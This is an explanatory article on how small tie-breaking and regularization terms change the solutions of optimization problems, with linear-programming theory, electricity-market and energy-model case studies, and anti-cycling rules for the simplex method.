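# How small tie-breaking terms in objectives can end up steering agent behavior

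## Ties, flat regions and the terms added to break them

A tie-breaking term is a small quantity that a designer adds to an objective so that an optimizer settles on one answer when several are equally good. Engineers use such terms in scheduling programs and electricity markets, and developers of AI systems add similar small terms to the rewards on which they train language models. The term's weight is often a thousandth or a millionth. When the options are otherwise tied, the term alone determines which one the optimizer chooses, however small its weight.

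An optimization problem consists of a set of options and an objective, which assigns each option a score. The main objective is the quantity the designer cares about and wants to maximize or minimize. An optimizer is whatever searches for the best score, such as a piece of software or a trained agent choosing its actions. Two options tie when the main objective scores them equally, and the optimal set contains all the options with the best score. A flat region is a set of options over which the main objective is constant or nearly constant, whether or not those options are optimal.

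An auxiliary term is a quantity that the designer adds to the main objective, usually multiplied by a small coefficient λ. It is a tie-breaking term if the designer intends it to affect the choice only among options that score equally on the main objective.

### One problem, three answers

Two equally productive machines run for x and y hours, with at most 10 hours between them, and the objective is to maximize x + y. The possible choices form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). The optimal set is the edge from (10, 0) to (0, 10), where every point reaches the maximum of 10, so (7, 3) is exactly as good as (2, 8). The line x + y = 7 is also a flat region, because the objective is constant along it, but its points are not optimal.

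This is a linear program, a problem in which the objective and all the limits are linear. *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (Spielman and Teng, 2008) describes the most popular way to solve such problems, the simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947. The method moves from corner to corner of the region of allowed options, each time to a better one, and stops when no move improves the objective. From (0, 0) it can move to (10, 0) or (0, 10), which both score 10. The pivot rule, which picks the next corner when there are several, decides between them. So even if the designer adds nothing to break the tie, it is broken by an implementation detail that nobody chose for that purpose.

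Adding 0.001x changes the objective to 1.001x + y. An hour of x now adds slightly more than an hour of y, so the only best point is (10, 0). Subtracting 0.001x instead makes (0, 10) the best point. Subtracting 0.001(x² + y²) penalizes lopsided splits, because the sum of squares is 100 at either end of the edge and 50 in the middle. The best point is then (5, 5). Reducing the total would not improve the objective, because at (5, 5) one more hour of x adds 1 and increases the penalty by only about 0.01.

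| Term added to x + y | Chosen point | x + y there | Full score, λ = 0.001 | Full score, λ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | anywhere on the edge | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| + λx | (10, 0) | 10 | 10.01 | 10.00001 |
| − λx | (0, 10) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| − λ(x² + y²) | (5, 5) | 10 | 9.95 | 9.99995 |

Making the coefficient a thousand times smaller changes the scores in the last column but not the chosen points. The optimizer maximizes f + λg, where f is the main objective and g is the auxiliary term. Any two options a and b from the optimal set have f(a) = f(b), so their full scores differ by λ(g(a) − g(b)). A smaller positive λ shrinks that difference but cannot reverse its sign, and the sign determines which of the two an optimizer that takes the highest score will prefer.

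The change in value is how much the term moves the best score, and the change in choice is how far it moves the option the optimizer picks. Adding 0.001x moves the best score by 0.01, one part in a thousand, but flipping the term's sign moves all ten hours from one machine to the other. A small coefficient keeps the change in value small but does not limit the change in choice. Someone who monitors only x + y will miss the shift, because the total is 10 in every case.

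In practice, exact ties are rarer than near ties, where the main-objective values of two options differ by so little that the auxiliary term can reverse their order. Suppose the second machine is slightly better and the main objective is x + 1.0005y. The best point is now (0, 10), with a value of 10.005, against 10 for (10, 0). Adding 0.001x raises (10, 0) to 10.01, so the optimizer switches to it and gives up 0.005 of the main objective. The size of the coefficient matters here, since with 0.000001x the optimizer stays at (0, 10). A safe coefficient has to be small relative to such gaps.

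### Primal and dual degeneracy

Linear programming has a word, degeneracy, for two different coincidences, and only one of them concerns the choice among different solutions.

In the plane, a corner is a point where two boundary lines cross. Adding the limit x ≤ 10 to the triangle rules out nothing new, but three lines now meet at (10, 0). Any two of them fix the point, so the corner has three descriptions. This is called primal degeneracy. The simplex method describes a corner by setting some variables (the nonbasic ones) to zero and working out the rest (the basic ones) from the constraints. *Degeneracy graphs* (Gal, 2001) defines the solution as primal degenerate if at least one basic variable is also zero. This is a nuisance in practice because the software can switch from one description to another without leaving the corner. *Degeneracy* (Vanderbei, 2019) gives an example in which the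 simplex method takes three steps and the second stays at the same point.

Geometrically, dual degeneracy means that the lines along which the main objective is constant run parallel to an edge of the region, so moving along that edge doesn't change the objective. Algebraically, it means that a nonbasic variable has a reduced cost of zero. A variable's reduced cost is the rate at which the objective changes when that variable rises from zero and the basic variables adjust to keep the constraints satisfied. At (10, 0) in the original triangle, y is nonbasic. If y rises by 1, x must fall by 1, so the objective changes by 1 − 1 = 0. The name comes from the dual, a companion problem that every linear program has, in which the same coincidence appears as a corner where more boundaries meet than are needed to define it.

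Tie-breaking among different solutions is thus a matter of dual degeneracy, whereas primal degeneracy means that several bases represent the same solution. Gal calls a zero reduced cost "the condition for a multiple optimal solution to exist", which is easy to read as a guarantee. Akbari and Barton (2018), in *An Improved Multi-Parametric Programming Algorithm for Flux Balance Analysis of Metabolic Networks*, note that dual degeneracy is necessary but not sufficient for several optimal solutions, and that the literature often treats it as sufficient.

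A reduced cost can be zero even when there is only one optimal solution. For example, adding x ≤ 5 and y ≤ 5 to x + y ≤ 10 turns the region into a square whose corner (5, 5) is the only point with a total of 10. Three lines meet at that corner. If the software describes it by the lines x = 5 and x + y = 10, it finds a reduced cost of zero, because moving along x + y = 10 leaves the total unchanged. But that move would push y above 5, which isn't allowed. By a result in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Duality Theory II*, a nondegenerate optimal solution to the dual does mean that the original problem has exactly one optimal solution.

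### Why designers want one answer

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) uses a linear program to decide which generators run, and generators often offer power at the same price. Under AEMO's *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024), two energy offers in the same region are tied if their prices, adjusted for losses, are within 0.000001 of each other. A tie-breaking term with a penalty factor of 0.000001 then shares output between them in proportion to the size of their offers. By default, AEMO applies no such term to offers of frequency control, the standby services that keep the grid's frequency stable. AEMO warns that the dispatch of tied offers there is random from one interval to the next and depends on how the solver reached its solution, so a generator can gain or lose business for reasons unrelated to its offer.

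Breaking ties matters more when each answer feeds into the next problem. Flux balance analysis, a method in biology, predicts a cell's reaction rates by solving a linear program that maximizes growth. Large models contain thousands of reactions, and many combinations of rates reach the same maximum. The dynamic version solves this program repeatedly as the cells use up nutrients and release products. *Probing interspecies metabolic interactions within a synthetic binary microbiome using genome-scale modeling* describes how the computed optimum can switch between equally good solutions from one time point to the next, which living cells cannot do.

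Such switching can also make a simulation very slow. In *DFBAlab*, Gomez, Höffner and Barton (2014) simulated algae and yeast growing together. An earlier simulator with no rule for ties took more than 3,900 seconds to simulate one hour, and its results were inaccurate. Their program, which has such a rule, simulated 24 hours in 82 seconds. Not all of that gap is due to ties. The older program was using an integration method unsuited to the problem, although with a suitable one it had still not finished after 10,000 seconds, and the newer program also handles infeasible problems better. In a simpler simulation of a single bacterium, where the two programs agreed, the newer one took 7.7 seconds and the older one 6.6, because the rule requires solving extra linear programs.

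Ties do not always do harm. *Dynamic metabolic modelling of overproduced protein secretion in Streptomyces lividans* reports that alternative versions of the method diverged at particular moments but tended to come back together, and their overall trajectories were practically the same. However, one of the four solver libraries tested in the study gave different results.

Sometimes the designer also has a mild preference, such as an even split or a plan that changes smoothly. Akbari and Barton point out that the "best" of the optimal solutions depends on the application. In model predictive control, where a controller keeps recomputing its plan as conditions change, engineers want every variable to move continuously. A strictly convex term achieves this. It is bowl-shaped with no flat stretch, like x² + y², so it has a single lowest point on any optimal edge. A linear term doesn't guarantee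 continuous movement and can even fail to break the tie. Adding 0.001(x + y) to the example would leave the whole edge optimal.

### Lexicographic order

A lexicographic order breaks ties without a coefficient. A lower-priority objective counts only where all the higher ones are exactly tied, just as a dictionary compares words by their second letter only if the first letters match. To optimize in this order, a program finds the best value of the top objective, adds that value as a constraint, optimizes the next objective, and repeats this down the list. In the triangle, it would first find that x + y can reach 10, then hold x + y at 10 and maximize x, which gives (10, 0). In the near tie, with main objective x + 1.0005y, it would stay at (0, 10), because no gain in x can make up for any loss on the main objective.

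Gomez and colleagues used this method, with six ranked objectives for the yeast and five for the algae. They then reversed the algae's fourth objective, which had been to consume as little oxygen and release as much as possible. Because this objective ranked below feasibility, growth and acetate consumption, reversing it could not reduce the algae's growth at any given moment. Yet the simulated culture settled into a different daily cycle, which started with 0.71 grams of yeast per litre, compared with 1.10 in the original, and more than twice as much ethanol. None of the algae's objectives involved yeast, but there was less yeast because the algae's choice among equally good options changed the water that both species lived in.

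The researchers acknowledge that the reversed version is biologically unrealistic, because the simulated algae take in unlimited hydrogen ions and turn oxygen into water until they hit a limit. They recommend choosing lower priorities that make biological sense. This is sound advice, but it implies that the fourth item on the list is a substantive claim about how algae behave rather than a numerical convenience.

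### Terms that are meant to cost something

Many auxiliary terms are trade-off terms rather than tie-breakers, meaning the designer expects them to lower the main objective in return for something else. Suppose the machines wear out faster the longer they run, and the owner subtracts 0.2(x² + y²) to account for it. The best point is now (2.5, 2.5), and the total falls from 10 to 5, which may be what the owner wanted. With a coefficient of 0.001, the same formula made (5, 5) the best point without lowering the total.

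You can't tell from the coefficient alone whether a term is a tie-breaker or a deliberate trade-off. AEMO's schedule also has a penalty used to gradually reduce the flow on a line between regions before an outage. The operator sets it at 1.1 times the forecast price difference across the line, divided by the market's price cap, so that it can outweigh a price difference of about that size but still give way before it causes a price spike. This term is a deliberate trade-off, yet its factor ranges from 1.2 down to 0.0000000006, which is more than a thousand times smaller than the tie-breaker's.

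The difference between a tie-break and a trade-off is whether the designer has agreed to give up any of the main objective. In the near tie, a designer who added 0.001x only to get a single answer got a trade-off instead, and lost 0.005 of the main objective.

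## When an added term only breaks ties and when it changes the answer

### The gap condition

When the list of options is finite, you can check whether the coefficient λ is small enough by comparing the gap with the range. The gap is the difference between the best and next-best values of the main objective, counting tied options as a single value. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that the auxiliary term gives to any option. If λ times the range is smaller than the gap, the term can only affect which option is chosen from the optimal set. This is because every option in that set beats every option outside it by at least the gap on the main objective, and the term can offset at most λ times the range.

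Suppose options A and C both have a main value of 1.00, option B has 0.99, and the auxiliary scores run from 0 to 1. B trails by 0.01 in main value, and its auxiliary score can exceed the others by at most 1, so any positive coefficient below 0.01 can break the tie between A and C but cannot make B win.

| Option | Main value | Auxiliary score | Full score, λ = 0.1 | Full score, λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
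| A | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0000 |
| B | 0.99 | 1 | 1.09 | 0.9950 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.3 | 1.03 | 1.0015 |

With λ = 0.1, the optimizer picks B, which scores 0.01 below the best option on the main objective. With λ = 0.005, it picks C, breaking the tie as the designer intended.

The gap condition is sufficient but not necessary. B's auxiliary score is only 0.7 higher than C's, so C wins for any λ below 0.01/0.7 (about 0.014). Finding this limit requires comparing C with every option that has a better auxiliary score, whereas the gap condition requires only two numbers. In the near tie between the two machines, the corners were 0.005 apart and the term had a range of 10, so the safe limit was 0.0005 and a coefficient of 0.001 was too large.

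Even if the coefficient λ fails the test, the loss on the main objective is at most λ times the range of the added term, because otherwise the optimizer would have done better by staying with the best option for that objective. González-Sanz and Nutz (2024) give this bound for a quadratic term in *Quantitative Convergence of Quadratically Regularized Linear Programs* and note that a similar one holds for any added term. The option chosen can still be very different from the best one, even when the loss is small.

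### Why linear programs have a safe range

In a linear program, the options form a continuous region. Non-optimal points can come arbitrarily close to the best value, so there is no gap between the best value and the rest. Mangasarian and Meyer (1979) proved in *Nonlinear Perturbation of Linear Programs* that, for a wide class of auxiliary terms, a small enough coefficient still ensures that the added term only breaks ties. Their result concerns minimization, so from here on the optimizer minimizes f + λg.

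Mangasarian and Meyer show that in a linear program the main objective gets worse by at least a fixed amount α for every unit of distance from the optimal set. If the auxiliary term has coefficient λ and can't improve by more than K per unit of distance, it can offset at most λK of that loss per unit. Any λ below α/K therefore keeps the solution in the optimal set.

Friedlander and Tseng (2006), in *Exact Regularization of Convex Programs*, worked out the threshold for convex programs, which include linear programs. In a convex program, the allowed region has no dents and the objective has no separate dips. They call an added term an exact regularization if, for every coefficient below some positive threshold, all solutions of the combined problem also solve the original one.

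The threshold comes from what they call the selection problem. Let p* be the best value of the main objective. The selection problem is to minimize g(x) over the allowed points with f(x) ≤ p*, and its solution x* is the point that an ideal tie-breaker would pick. A Lagrange multiplier for the limit f(x) ≤ p* is a number μ, zero or larger, for which

g(x*) ≤ g(x) + μ(f(x) − p*) for every allowed x.

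The multiplier μ is an upper bound on how much the optimizer can reduce the auxiliary term per unit of the main objective it gives up. If μ* is the smallest μ that satisfies the inequality, the threshold for the coefficient is 1/μ*. If μ* is zero, the auxiliary term only breaks ties, however large its coefficient.

The proof takes one rearrangement. Multiplying the inequality by λ and using f(x*) = p* gives

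[f(x) + λg(x)] − [f(x*) + λg(x*)] ≥ (1 − λμ*)(f(x) − p*).

If λ is below 1/μ*, then 1 − λμ* is positive. Outside the optimal set, f(x) − p* is also positive, so x* has a strictly better full score than x. Inside the optimal set, f is constant and x* has the lowest g by definition.

Friedlander and Tseng also prove the converse. If a point of the optimal set still solves the combined problem for some coefficient λ, then 1/λ is a multiplier. So a safe range exists exactly when the selection problem has a multiplier. For linear programs, it always has one if the auxiliary term is convex and finite everywhere, including outside the allowed region.

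Their smallest example is to minimize x over x ≥ 0 with the auxiliary term |x − 1|, weighted by λ. The main objective is lowest at 0 and the auxiliary term at 1. Between those points the full score is x + λ(1 − x), which equals λ + (1 − λ)x. This rises with x when λ is below 1, so the solution is 0, and falls when λ is above 1, so the solution is 1. When λ is exactly 1, every point from 0 to 1 is a solution. A designer who raised λ step by step from 0.1 to 0.99 would see no change in the solution, but at 1.01 it would jump from 0 to 1.

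A quadratic term changes the answer gradually rather than all at once. González-Sanz and Nutz consider minimizing −x + λx² for x between 0 and 1. The solution stays at 1 until λ reaches 0.5, then falls as 1/(2λ), so it is 0.5 at λ = 1.

For a linear program with a term of this kind, they also give a formula for the threshold. It considers each non-optimal corner towards which the penalty initially falls from x*. For each of these corners, it divides the increase in the main objective from x* to the corner by the amount the penalty would fall over the same distance if it kept falling at its initial rate. The threshold is the smallest of these ratios.

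This formula implies that the threshold is at least Δ/(2BD), where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best corners, B is the largest distance of any allowed point from the origin, and D is the largest distance between two allowed points. In the example, Δ, B and D all equal 1, so the bound is 0.5, which is the true threshold.

### Finding the threshold

Thresholds vary widely in practice. Friedlander (2005), in *Exact Regularization of Linear Programs*, computed them for 26 linear programs, six random and 20 from a standard library of test problems. The added term was the sum of the variables' absolute values, which favors solutions with few nonzero entries. The thresholds ranged from 0.0000014 to 0.99, and a coefficient of 0.0001 would have been safe in about 85 percent of the problems. In one random problem with 1,000 variables, adding the term reduced the number of nonzero entries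 in the solver's solution from 997 to 102, and the main objective's value stayed the same to within the solver's precision.

Friedlander calculated each threshold by solving the original problem and then the selection problem. Two decades later, there is still no way to calculate a threshold directly from the problem data, according to *Average-case thresholds for exact regularization of linear programs* (Friedlander, Kubal and colleagues, 2025). This limits the exact threshold's usefulness, since anyone who has solved the selection problem already has the answer the term was supposed to produce.

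Friedlander and colleagues therefore ask what the threshold is likely to be when the costs are random. In one case, n variables each lie between −1 and 1, the costs are drawn from a normal distribution, and the auxiliary term is half the sum of squares. Each variable stays at its limit as long as the absolute value of its cost is at least λ, so the threshold is the smallest of the n absolute costs. They show that its average is at least 1/(4n), and that this bound is tight up to a constant factor. The Δ/(2BD) bound guarantees only about 1/n². For a thousand variables that is too low by a factor of roughly a thousand, but the better estimate also shrinks as the problem grows, so a coefficient that was safe in a small prototype may be too large for the full model.

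If solving the extra problems takes too much computation, Friedlander suggests repeatedly lowering the coefficient until the answer stops changing, a shortcut from earlier work. The coefficient is then probably, but not certainly, below the threshold. In the table above, the optimizer picks B at λ = 0.1 and would still pick B at 0.02, so someone who tried only those two values would settle on the wrong option.

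### When every positive coefficient moves the answer

Outside linear programming, there may be no safe range. Friedlander and Tseng show this with a problem from semidefinite programming, in which the variables form a symmetric matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. For a two-by-two matrix, the allowed region is a cone with a curved surface. The problem is to minimize x₃ subject to x₁² ≤ x₂x₃, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₃ ≥ 0.

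The best value is x₃ = 0. This forces x₁ to be 0 and leaves x₂ free, so the optimal set is a straight line along the surface of the cone. The auxiliary term is |x₁ − 1| + |x₂ − 1| + |x₃|, and on that line it is lowest at (0, 1, 0). An ideal tie-breaker would return that point, but for every positive λ the combined problem has a different solution:

x₁ = λ/(2(1 + λ)), x₂ = 1, x₃ = x₁².

At λ = 0.001, x₁ is about 0.0005 and x₃ about 0.00000025. The solution approaches (0, 1, 0) as λ shrinks but never reaches it, and x₃ is always above its minimum.

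The difference comes from the curved surface. Starting from (0, 1, 0), raising x₁ by a small amount t requires x₃ to rise by only t². The auxiliary term falls by about t, or roughly 1/t per unit increase in the main objective. This rate grows without limit as t approaches zero, so no finite multiplier exists. A smoother auxiliary term doesn't help. When Friedlander and Tseng replace the absolute values with squares, the solution still moves at every positive coefficient.

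The same failure occurs in a linear program if the auxiliary term is infinitely steep at the solution. Mangasarian and Meyer give the example of minimizing x over x ≥ 0 with the added term −√x, weighted by λ. The added term moves the solution from 0 to λ²/4, so no positive λ, however small, preserves the original solution. The change may be harmless in practice, since with λ = 0.001 it is only 0.00000025.

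Entropy terms, which reward spreading weight over many options, have this property too. Friedlander and colleagues point out that such a term is never exact when the variables are shares that add up to one, because its slope is infinite wherever a share reaches zero. Suppose an optimizer can split its choice between two options worth 1.00 and 0.99, with an entropy bonus weighted by λ = 0.005. The best mixture gives the worse option a share of 1/(1 + e²), or about 12 percent. The gap condition does not prevent this, even though the entropy of two shares ranges only from 0 to 0.69, because the mixtures form a continuous set. The share falls very fast as λ shrinks, to about 0.005 percent at λ = 0.001.

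### How flatness magnifies the shift

If there is no safe range, how far a given coefficient moves the answer depends on how flat the main objective is around its optimum. For example, if the main objective has its minimum at zero, adding the term −0.001x pulls the answer to the right.

For x², the new minimum is where 2x = 0.001, so the answer moves to 0.0005. For x⁴, the new minimum is where 4x³ = 0.001, so the answer moves to about 0.063, 126 times as far. The loss on the main objective is tiny in both cases, at 0.00000025 for x² and about 0.000016 for x⁴.

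| Main objective | Solution with −0.001x added | Solution with −0.000001x added |
|---|---|---|
| absolute value of x | 0 | 0 |
| x² | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 |
| x⁴ | 0.063 | 0.0063 |
| x¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| constant, with x between −1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

Making the coefficient a thousand times smaller moves the x² answer a thousand times closer to zero, but the x⁴ answer only ten times closer. With x¹⁰, the distance falls by less than two thirds. The last row is an exact tie, so shrinking the coefficient does not move the answer.

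Friedlander and Tseng prove a general version of this pattern. If the main objective rises at least in proportion to d^γ, where d is the distance from the optimal set, then the solution's distance satisfies d^(γ − 1) ≤ Cλ for some constant C. This distance is at most proportional to λ when γ = 2, and to the cube root of λ when γ = 4. When γ = 1, which covers linear programs, the distance is exactly zero once λ is small enough.

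Growth this steep is also nearly necessary for added terms to only break ties. If the main objective is smooth, the constraints are linear and the optimal set is bounded, then without such growth some quadratic term will move the answer off the optimal set, however small its coefficient. So a designer with a smooth, rounded main objective shouldn't expect an added term to leave the answer exactly where it was.

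### Fixing the main optimum first

The alternative to a weighted sum is the lexicographic method, which here has two stages. The first finds p*, and the second solves the selection problem. Below the threshold, the weighted sum gives the same answer. Above it, or where there is no threshold, only the two-stage method keeps the main objective at its best value.

The weighted sum remains popular partly because it needs only one run. Adding a strongly convex term (one that curves upwards at least as much as some fixed bowl) can also make that run easier, because it gives the problem a smooth dual, for which fast algorithms exist. The two-stage method never gives up any of the main objective, so it suits a tie-breaker but not a trade-off term.

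Two-stage solving is also less exact in software than in theory. Solvers work to a tolerance, so the second stage enforces something like f(x) ≤ p* + 0.000001. If the main objective is |x| and the tie-breaking term rewards larger x, this slack moves the answer by 0.000001. With x² it moves the answer by 0.001, and with x⁴ by about 0.03. In the semidefinite example, x₁ could rise to 0.001. Two-stage solving spares the designer from choosing a coefficient, but a flat main objective magnifies the tolerance much as it would magnify the effect of a small coefficient.

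### Storage cycling in energy models

Planners use large linear programs to find the cheapest mix of power plants and storage for a country. These models sometimes charge and discharge the same store in the same hour, which a single battery cannot do. *Reducing energy system model distortions from unintended storage cycling through variable costs* (Parzen, Kittel and colleagues, 2022) cites a review that found the problem in 12 of 18 established models.

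One cause is a tie between two ways of handling surplus power. When wind and solar produce more than is needed, the model can turn the generators down, which the industry calls curtailment, or run the surplus through storage and lose it in conversion. If neither option costs anything, the total cost is the same, and the model may use storage far more than necessary.

Modelers often use a yes-or-no variable to prevent a store from charging and discharging at the same time, but this makes the problem harder to solve. Parzen and colleagues instead proposed a small variable cost for each megawatt-hour (MWh) that passes through the generators or the store. They tested it in 124 simulations of a German power system with no carbon emissions, supplied by wind, solar and hydrogen storage. They raised the cost from zero to €1,000 per MWh on one component at a time and repeated the series at three levels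 of solver accuracy. With costs below €0.001 per MWh, simultaneous charging and discharging occurred in about 5,200 of the year's 8,760 hours at all three levels.

| Solver accuracy | Convergence tolerance | Lowest tested cost that removed cycling |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 part in 10,000 | €100 per MWh |
| Medium | 1 part in 100,000 | €10 per MWh |
| High | 1 part in 1,000,000 | €1 per MWh |

In theory any positive cost should break the tie, but the solver stops once it has shown that its solution is within the tolerance of the best possible cost, so it can ignore smaller differences. For a hypothetical system that costs €10 billion a year, a tolerance of one part in 10,000 is €1 million, so at €1 per MWh the solver could leave in a million MWh of pointless cycling. The results fit this explanation well, since the cost needed grew tenfold each time the tolerance did. However, they are coarse,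 because the researchers tested only powers of ten and changed a second tolerance at the same time.

A tie-breaking coefficient therefore has a lower limit as well as an upper one. At medium accuracy, a cost of €1 left only slight cycling, with the hydrogen fuel cell running the equivalent of 1,265 full-power hours a year instead of 1,244. Costs of €10 and above noticeably changed the total cost, and somewhere between €10 and €100 the model began to build a different mix of plants. Storage losses also multiply added costs. If a store returns a quarter of the energy put into it, each MWh it delivers carries the generation cost of four. At low accuracy, hardly any usable range was left, because a cost high enough to stop the cycling also distorted the rest of the plan.

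Parzen and colleagues recommend at least €1 per MWh for their model at its default settings, and warn that other models and solvers may need a different figure. They also argue that equipment wears out with use, and list published operating costs of €1.40 per MWh for onshore wind and €2.70 for offshore wind. If so, part of the added cost belonged in the main objective from the start. As an alternative, they propose solving the model twice, with the second run reducing losses while holding the total cost at its minimum, but they did not test this.

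Terms that are too small can also stop a solver from converging. *Harder, better, faster, stronger* (2024) describes a model of Bangalore's energy system with dummy costs used only to discourage unused capacity. In one version, these costs were so low that very different solutions had almost the same total cost. An interior-point solver, which moves through the inside of the allowed region instead of from corner to corner, repeatedly failed to converge. It converged when the modelers either raised the cost of transmission capacity a hundredfold or capped that capacity.

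Sometimes a store charges and discharges at the same time, or cycles, because doing so is profitable rather than because of a tie. Prat, Lusby and Pinson (2025), in *Sufficient A Priori Conditions for the Linear Relaxation of the Energy Storage Scheduling Problem*, study a single store that trades at given prices. When the price is zero, a schedule without cycling is always available that is equally profitable. When prices are positive and the store loses energy, cycling is strictly worse. But when prices are negative, the store is paid to consume, so wasting energy can be strictly profitable. At −€20 per MWh, a store with 80 percent round-trip efficiency could be paid €20 to take in 1 MWh and pay €16 to return 0.8 MWh, earning €4 without changing how much it holds. A tiny cost on storage use won't prevent this cycling because it is smaller than the gain.

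A renewable energy target can create the same kind of incentive. Kittel and Schill (2022), in *Renewable energy targets and unintended storage cycling*, examined models that must get a set share of their electricity from renewables. Curtailed wind power doesn't count towards the target, but wind power lost in storage may count. Cycling therefore lets the model meet the target with fewer wind turbines, which lowers the total cost, and coal plants make up the missing energy. Carbon dioxide emissions were 25 percent higher in the version that ignored storage losses when setting the target than in the version that counted them in full, although part of the increase came from the target being looser.

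This is an error in how the modelers wrote the target, since the optimizer correctly minimizes the cost it was given. A tie-breaking term is the wrong way to fix it. In the version of the target that ignored storage losses, cycling disappeared only when the variable cost of renewable generation exceeded €9,000 per MWh, compared with the €1 to €100 that broke the tie in the German model. Kittel and Schill advise against raising storage costs instead, because this distorts the choice between technologies. They recommend rewriting the target so that renewable generation must cover all storage losses. With an 80 percent target, this led to a renewable share of 81.16 percent by the more usual way of counting, an overshoot they consider acceptable.

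## Breaking ties by infinitely small amounts

A numerical tie-breaking coefficient has to be small enough not to override the main objective and large enough to affect the solver's result. Symbolic perturbation avoids having to find such a number. It breaks ties as if the data had shifted by infinitely small amounts, without giving those amounts numerical values. Researchers in linear programming developed the idea in the 1950s to keep the simplex method from running forever, and it later spread to geometry software.

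### Cycling at a degenerate corner

The simplex method tracks its position by its basis, the current set of basic variables. At each step, one nonbasic variable enters the basis and rises from zero until some basic variable falls to zero and leaves. If every step improves the objective, the method cannot return to an earlier basis. Since the number of bases is finite, it must eventually stop.

At a degenerate corner this argument fails. Some basic variable is already zero, so the entering variable may be unable to increase. The basis then changes, but the point and the objective stay the same. A series of such steps can lead back to its starting basis, and a fixed rule will then repeat the series forever. This is called cycling, and is unrelated to storage cycling in energy models.

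In a standard textbook example, the problem is to maximize

¾a − 20b + ½c − 6d

where a, b, c and d are zero or larger and must satisfy three constraints:

1. ¼a − 8b − c + 9d ≤ 0
2. ½a − 12b − ½c + 3d ≤ 0
3. c ≤ 1

The slack variables s₁, s₂ and s₃ measure how far each left side is below its limit. They form the first basis, with a, b, c and d all at zero. Suppose the entering variable is always the one that improves the objective fastest per unit, and that when two variables tie to leave, the first of them in the order s₁, s₂, s₃, a, b, c, d leaves.

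| Step | Enters | Tied to leave | Leaves | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | s₁ and s₂ | s₁ | 0 |
| 2 | b | no tie | s₂ | 0 |
| 3 | c | a and b | a | 0 |
| 4 | d | no tie | b | 0 |
| 5 | s₁ | c and d | c | 0 |
| 6 | s₂ | no tie | d | 0 |

After six steps the basis is s₁, s₂ and s₃ again. The best value is 1.25, at a = c = 1, and the method never reaches it.

Cycling rarely happens in practice, but degeneracy is common. Im and Wolkowicz (2023) prove in *Revisiting Degeneracy, Strict Feasibility, Stability, in Linear Programming* that if the constraints force even one variable to be zero in every allowed solution, every corner of the feasible region is degenerate.

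### The lexicographic ratio test

*Simulation of Simplicity* (Edelsbrunner and Mücke, 1990) traces the cure to work by Charnes in 1952 and by Dantzig, Orden and Wolfe in 1955. The cure adds ε to the limit in the first constraint, ε² to the second, ε³ to the third and so on, where ε is a positive number as small as the argument requires. In the example, the limits become ε, ε² and 1 + ε³.

When a enters, the first constraint limits it to 4ε and the second to 2ε². For small ε the second limit is smaller, so there is no longer a tie, and s₂ leaves instead of s₁. Then c enters and rises to 1 + ε³, where the third constraint stops it. No further step would improve the objective, so the method stops after two steps. Setting ε to zero gives a = c = 1 and an objective value of 1.25.

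The method can't cycle on the shifted problem. Each basic variable equals a constant plus a combination of powers of ε. The coefficients in that combination form a row of an invertible matrix, so they can't all be zero. For small enough ε, therefore, no basic variable is zero, every step improves the objective, and no basis can recur.

The program never needs a value for ε. For each row, it lists the constant and the coefficients of ε, ε² and ε³, in that order, and divides the list by the row's coefficient for the entering variable. In the first step, this gives (0, 4, 0, 0) for the first row and (0, 0, 2, 0) for the second. The first entries are equal, so the program compares the second entries and chooses the second row, because 0 is less than 4. This comparison is called the lexicographic ratio test. It takes little extra work because the coefficients are already in the slack variables'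 columns of the simplex table.

The order of the constraints is arbitrary, but it affects the path. If the second constraint gets ε and the first gets ε², s₁ leaves at the first step, and the method takes five steps to reach the same answer.

Robert Bland published a rule in 1977 that prevents cycling without using ε. Among the variables that would improve the objective, the lowest-numbered one enters, and among those tied to leave, the lowest-numbered one leaves. If the variables are numbered in the order used for the table, Bland's rule takes the same first three steps. At the fourth it brings in s₁ instead of d, and it reaches the optimum at the sixth. The rule is easy to program but usually slow, since it ignores how much each variable would improve the objective. Im and Wolkowicz point out that techniques for dealing with degeneracy often lead to stalling, where the method takes many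 steps to leave a degenerate corner.

### Perturbing costs instead of constraints

Shifting the constraints mainly determines how the method describes a corner, which is the problem of primal degeneracy. It can also affect which of several optimal corners the method reaches, but only by changing the path. Shifting the costs determines which solution is best. In the two-machine problem, replacing x + y with (1 + ε)x + (1 + ε²)y makes (10, 0) the only optimal point. If the designer had swapped the names x and y, all ten hours would go to the other machine.

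*Revisiting a Cutting Plane Method for Perfect Matchings* (Chen, Cheung and colleagues, 2019) examines an algorithm that depends on such a shift. A perfect matching divides all the points of a network into linked pairs, and the task is to find the one whose links have the lowest total weight. The algorithm, published by Chandrasekaran, Végh and Vempala in 2016, solves a series of linear programs, adding and dropping constraints along the way. Each program must have only one optimal solution, so the algorithm numbers the links in an arbitrary order and adds 2⁻ⁱ to the weight of link i. The first link gets an extra half, the second an extra quarter, and so on.

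If the original costs are whole numbers, these additions can never make a higher-cost matching beat a lower-cost one. Matchings with different costs differ by at least 1, and the additions total less than 1, so the additions satisfy the gap condition. They also break every tie, because no two different sets of these fractions have the same sum.

Each link's addition is larger than all the later ones combined, so among the minimum-cost matchings, the method avoids link 1 if it can, then link 2, and so on down the list. Suppose four people sit around a square table, and each can work with either neighbor at a cost of 1. If the links are numbered 1 to 4 around the table, one perfect matching uses links 1 and 3, and the other uses links 2 and 4. Their additions total 0.625 and 0.3125, so the method picks the second. Starting the numbering one link further around the table would give everyone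 a different partner.

The fractions soon become too small for ordinary software. Chen and colleagues note that storing 4 + 2⁻¹⁰⁰ takes more than 100 binary digits, while the usual number format holds 53. In a network with hundreds of links, the solver rounds away the smallest additions and the ties return.

Omitting the additions doesn't work either. Chen and colleagues tried a simplified version that always took the lexicographically smallest optimal solution but left the dual problem unperturbed. It solved more than 2,000 randomly generated networks correctly before they found one, which they named the "dancing robot", that sent it into an infinite loop. With a random numbering of the links, the same version would very probably have solved that network too, so the arbitrary numbering could determine whether the program found an answer.

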